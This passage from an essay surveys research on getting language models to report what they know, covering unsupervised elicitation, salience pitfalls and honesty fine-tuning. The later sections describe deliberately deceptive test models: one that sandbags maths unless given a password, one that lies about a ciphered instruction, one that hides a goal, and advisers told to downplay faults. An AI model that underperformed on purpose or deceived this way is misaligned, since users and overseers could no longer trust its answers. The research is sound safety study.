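Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on chess puzzles rated below various difficulty cutoffs, from 800 to 1,300, and tested them on the full range. The ratings are based on how human players do against the puzzles. The models improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or more they did about as well as before the fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Results were better on language benchmarks, where large models often performed well after training only on easy examples. Adding harder examples still generally raised their accuracy, even though every label was correct.

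When a model fails a hard puzzle, it may be able to find the best move but have learnt to play the kind of move that solves easy puzzles, or it may be unable to find the best move. Christiano's design tries to remove the ambiguity between these two explanations, neither of which would show that the model was predicting a weak player.

Other experiments from 2023 come closer to the human predictor. They used reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. Reward models fine-tuned to judge responses to ordinary requests, such as one for a healthy grocery list, were poor at judging answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They tended to prefer responses that resembled internet text over honest ones. The fine-tuning data contained no false answers about misconceptions, so the preference probably came from the text the models had learnt from earlier. But imitating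 internet writers is different from predicting the labeller, and correct answers to these questions have also been published.

### Labels from the model itself

Another way to avoid human errors is to do without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of examples and then fine-tuned it on its own labels. They looked for the labelling that maximises

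α · Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where *y*ᵢ is the label for example *x*ᵢ, *P* is the model's own probability, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high if the model can infer each label from the rest, which suggests that all of them follow one idea. Giving every example the same label would also make them easy to infer, so the second part counts logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

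Checking every possible labelling would take far too long. The search starts with about eight examples labelled at random. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and occasionally when the score falls, which helps it escape poor starting labels.

This table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models after fine-tuning on different labels.

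| Task | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers in TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Telling which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On a further task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the model's own labels gave 68.0 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for ordinary human labels. The researchers also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant, using a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons the model had labelled itself. On average, this assistant scored as well as a version trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

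In the TruthfulQA experiment, the search mostly found the true labels. This is encouraging because labels that follow misinformed people's opinions should also be easy to infer from one another, if the model can predict those opinions. But, as with the probes, labels that followed informed opinion would have scored just as well.

Guessing a blogger's gender from a post is closer to a question that people can't answer. Five annotators got about 60 per cent right on a test sample, while the model got 80 per cent. The model therefore had knowledge that the annotators lacked, and the method brought it out without their help. Giving the model examples with human labels, only 53.8 per cent of which were correct, did not bring it out. The experimenters could measure accuracy because the bloggers had reported their gender. Training to predict text directly rewards picking up signs of who is writing,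 so this kind of knowledge may be unusually easy to bring out.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the models were just tolerant of mistakes. They randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels, and the model's own labels still gave better results. This looks like the reverse of the result with science questions, where random mistakes did the least harm. The results probably differ because the systematic mistakes come from different sources. A weak supervisor's mistakes train the student to follow the supervisor's rule, whereas a model's own mistakes fit what it has already learned about the task, so training on them neither disrupts that learning nor corrects it.

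The method also fails on some concepts, because its search can find only those that are salient to the model, meaning that they already stand out in how it represents the examples. The researchers made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to pick the better poem. It did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun is not part of its concept of a good poem.

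*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why such methods can match training on correct labels. It treats coherence, the joint likelihood of a model's answers, as a description length, with the pretrained model as the prior. Answers that are likely together take few bits to describe. Christiano also compared the honest answerer and the human predictor by description length, but here a language model determines the number of bits. Since such a model learns by predicting human writing, a consistent set of human opinions may also take few bits, and the method works only if the truth takes fewer.

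### When something else stands out more than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In most of them, truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and the model can answer every question. The researchers built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested methods that use no labels and others that train on easy questions.

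To test salience, the researchers took pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and gave one of the two, chosen at random, a distinguishing feature. In one version the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with that solution. In others the solution had extra punctuation or used a different tense. The methods performed worse with the features that stood out most. The researchers also tested the methods on political statements, each labelled with a fact-checker's rating and the political side it favoured. Most methods sorted the statements by political side even when the prompt asked which were correct.

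For the second challenge, the experiments used sequences of computer commands and tested whether the methods could still pick out malicious ones when 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe. Developers who look for rare sabotage will usually have data like the last two cases, where methods designed for balanced data can go wrong. The OpenAI confidence term has a related weakness, because it sets its threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes".

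The third challenge mixes solutions to maths problems with political claims that facts can't settle. A good method should be confident about the maths and give the political claims scores in the middle. This is a small version of the difficulty with open questions, which a method still has to score even if it expects every statement to be true or false.

All the existing methods did significantly worse on these datasets than on ordinary ones, and none was reliable on any of the three challenges. Training on easy labelled questions didn't fix this. The easy set consisted of statements about which of two numbers is larger, where the labels are certain but provide little information about what makes a longer argument correct. Combining easy labels with unlabelled hard examples, or combining several predictors found without labels, helped only sometimes.

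Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more salient than truth. If they are, removing human labels doesn't rule out the human predictor, because the model can find people's opinions in its own representation of the examples. The character who agrees with a solution is a mild version of this, since the prompt states the character's opinion and that opinion is unrelated to whether the solution is correct. A harder case would be a mistake that nearly everyone makes. The experiments are also a limited test of the search by Wen and colleagues, because they used Llama 3.1 models with prompts and probes, and replaced the search with a procedure that needs less compute and feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples. Earlier work had found the resulting labels about as accurate as those from the search.

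### Training honesty on unrelated questions

Developers might also teach a model to be honest on subjects where they can recognise honesty, and hope that it carries over to other subjects. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried this at Anthropic on five kinds of dishonest model in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They used no training labels that required understanding of the tests.

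The training data start from about 10,000 sets of instructions that tell a model to deceive people. In one, a car adviser has to play down serious faults. A user then asks whether the adviser has deceptive instructions, or whether its earlier reassurance about grinding brakes was honest. The model is trained to admit the deception. Fine-tuning on examples like these raised the average honesty rate in the five tests from 27 to 52 per cent, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 per cent. Further training on code, ordinary instructions or web text had clearly less effect, so the improvement didn't come only from the models forgetting how they had learnt to lie.

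One test closely resembles the problem of a model that copies a weaker answerer. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 on maths problems to imitate the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 when the prompt contained a password, and the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 otherwise. Without the password, it gave worse answers than it could. The best intervention recovered 58 per cent of its performance with the password, without using any correct solutions to the test problems. The weaker model's mistakes were at least partly predictable, and the copying model was able to give the stronger answers, so this counts as a departure from faulty labels.

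It is less clear whether the locked model believed something other than what it wrote, but Wang and colleagues found some evidence that it did. When they quoted its solutions back to it without the password and asked whether the solutions contained false statements, its answers separated false solutions from true ones with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. However, people can solve these maths problems, and the researchers had built the copying into the model with a switch. A model that gradually learned to predict human answers during training might have no such switch.

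In another test, the model follows an instruction written in a simple cipher, then denies knowing what the instruction says. Someone who can't read the cipher can't tell whether the denial is honest, so this test better represents questions that the asker can't check. With the best intervention, the model was honest about 80 per cent of the time. Results were poorer when the model had a hidden goal, which it revealed in 36 per cent of cases after honesty fine-tuning and 10 per cent with prompting. The researchers were unsure how high this rate could go, because the model might not have known its goal in the way it knows a fact.

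However, the confessions in the training data don't separate the honest answerer from the human predictor. Anyone who reads the car adviser's instructions can see that it is deceiving people, so a model that predicts an informed reader's opinion would also learn to confess. The results show that training can overcome a model's tendency to say what it knows is false. A human predictor would give the mistaken human answer even without that tendency, because it has learnt that the correct answer is the one a human would give.

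A more recent negative result suggests that true labels alone teach less about honesty than confessions do. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports on models trained with either true or false labels to identify an author's gender. In some of the false examples, the reasoning favoured a female author but the final answer was "male". The tests covered unrelated subjects, including 90 questions on topics that the Chinese state censors, questions with false premises, and flattery. Training changed the models in the same way whether the labels were true or false.

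If true labels had made the models more honest in general, or false ones more dishonest, the two groups' results should have differed. The plain strategy depends on true labels like these, which give the right answer without mentioning honesty. One narrow task is weak evidence about how a large and varied set of correct answers would affect a model. But it suggests that a model trained on false labels can learn which answers to give in that task without learning to deceive people elsewhere, and that a model trained on true labels may likewise learn only the task.
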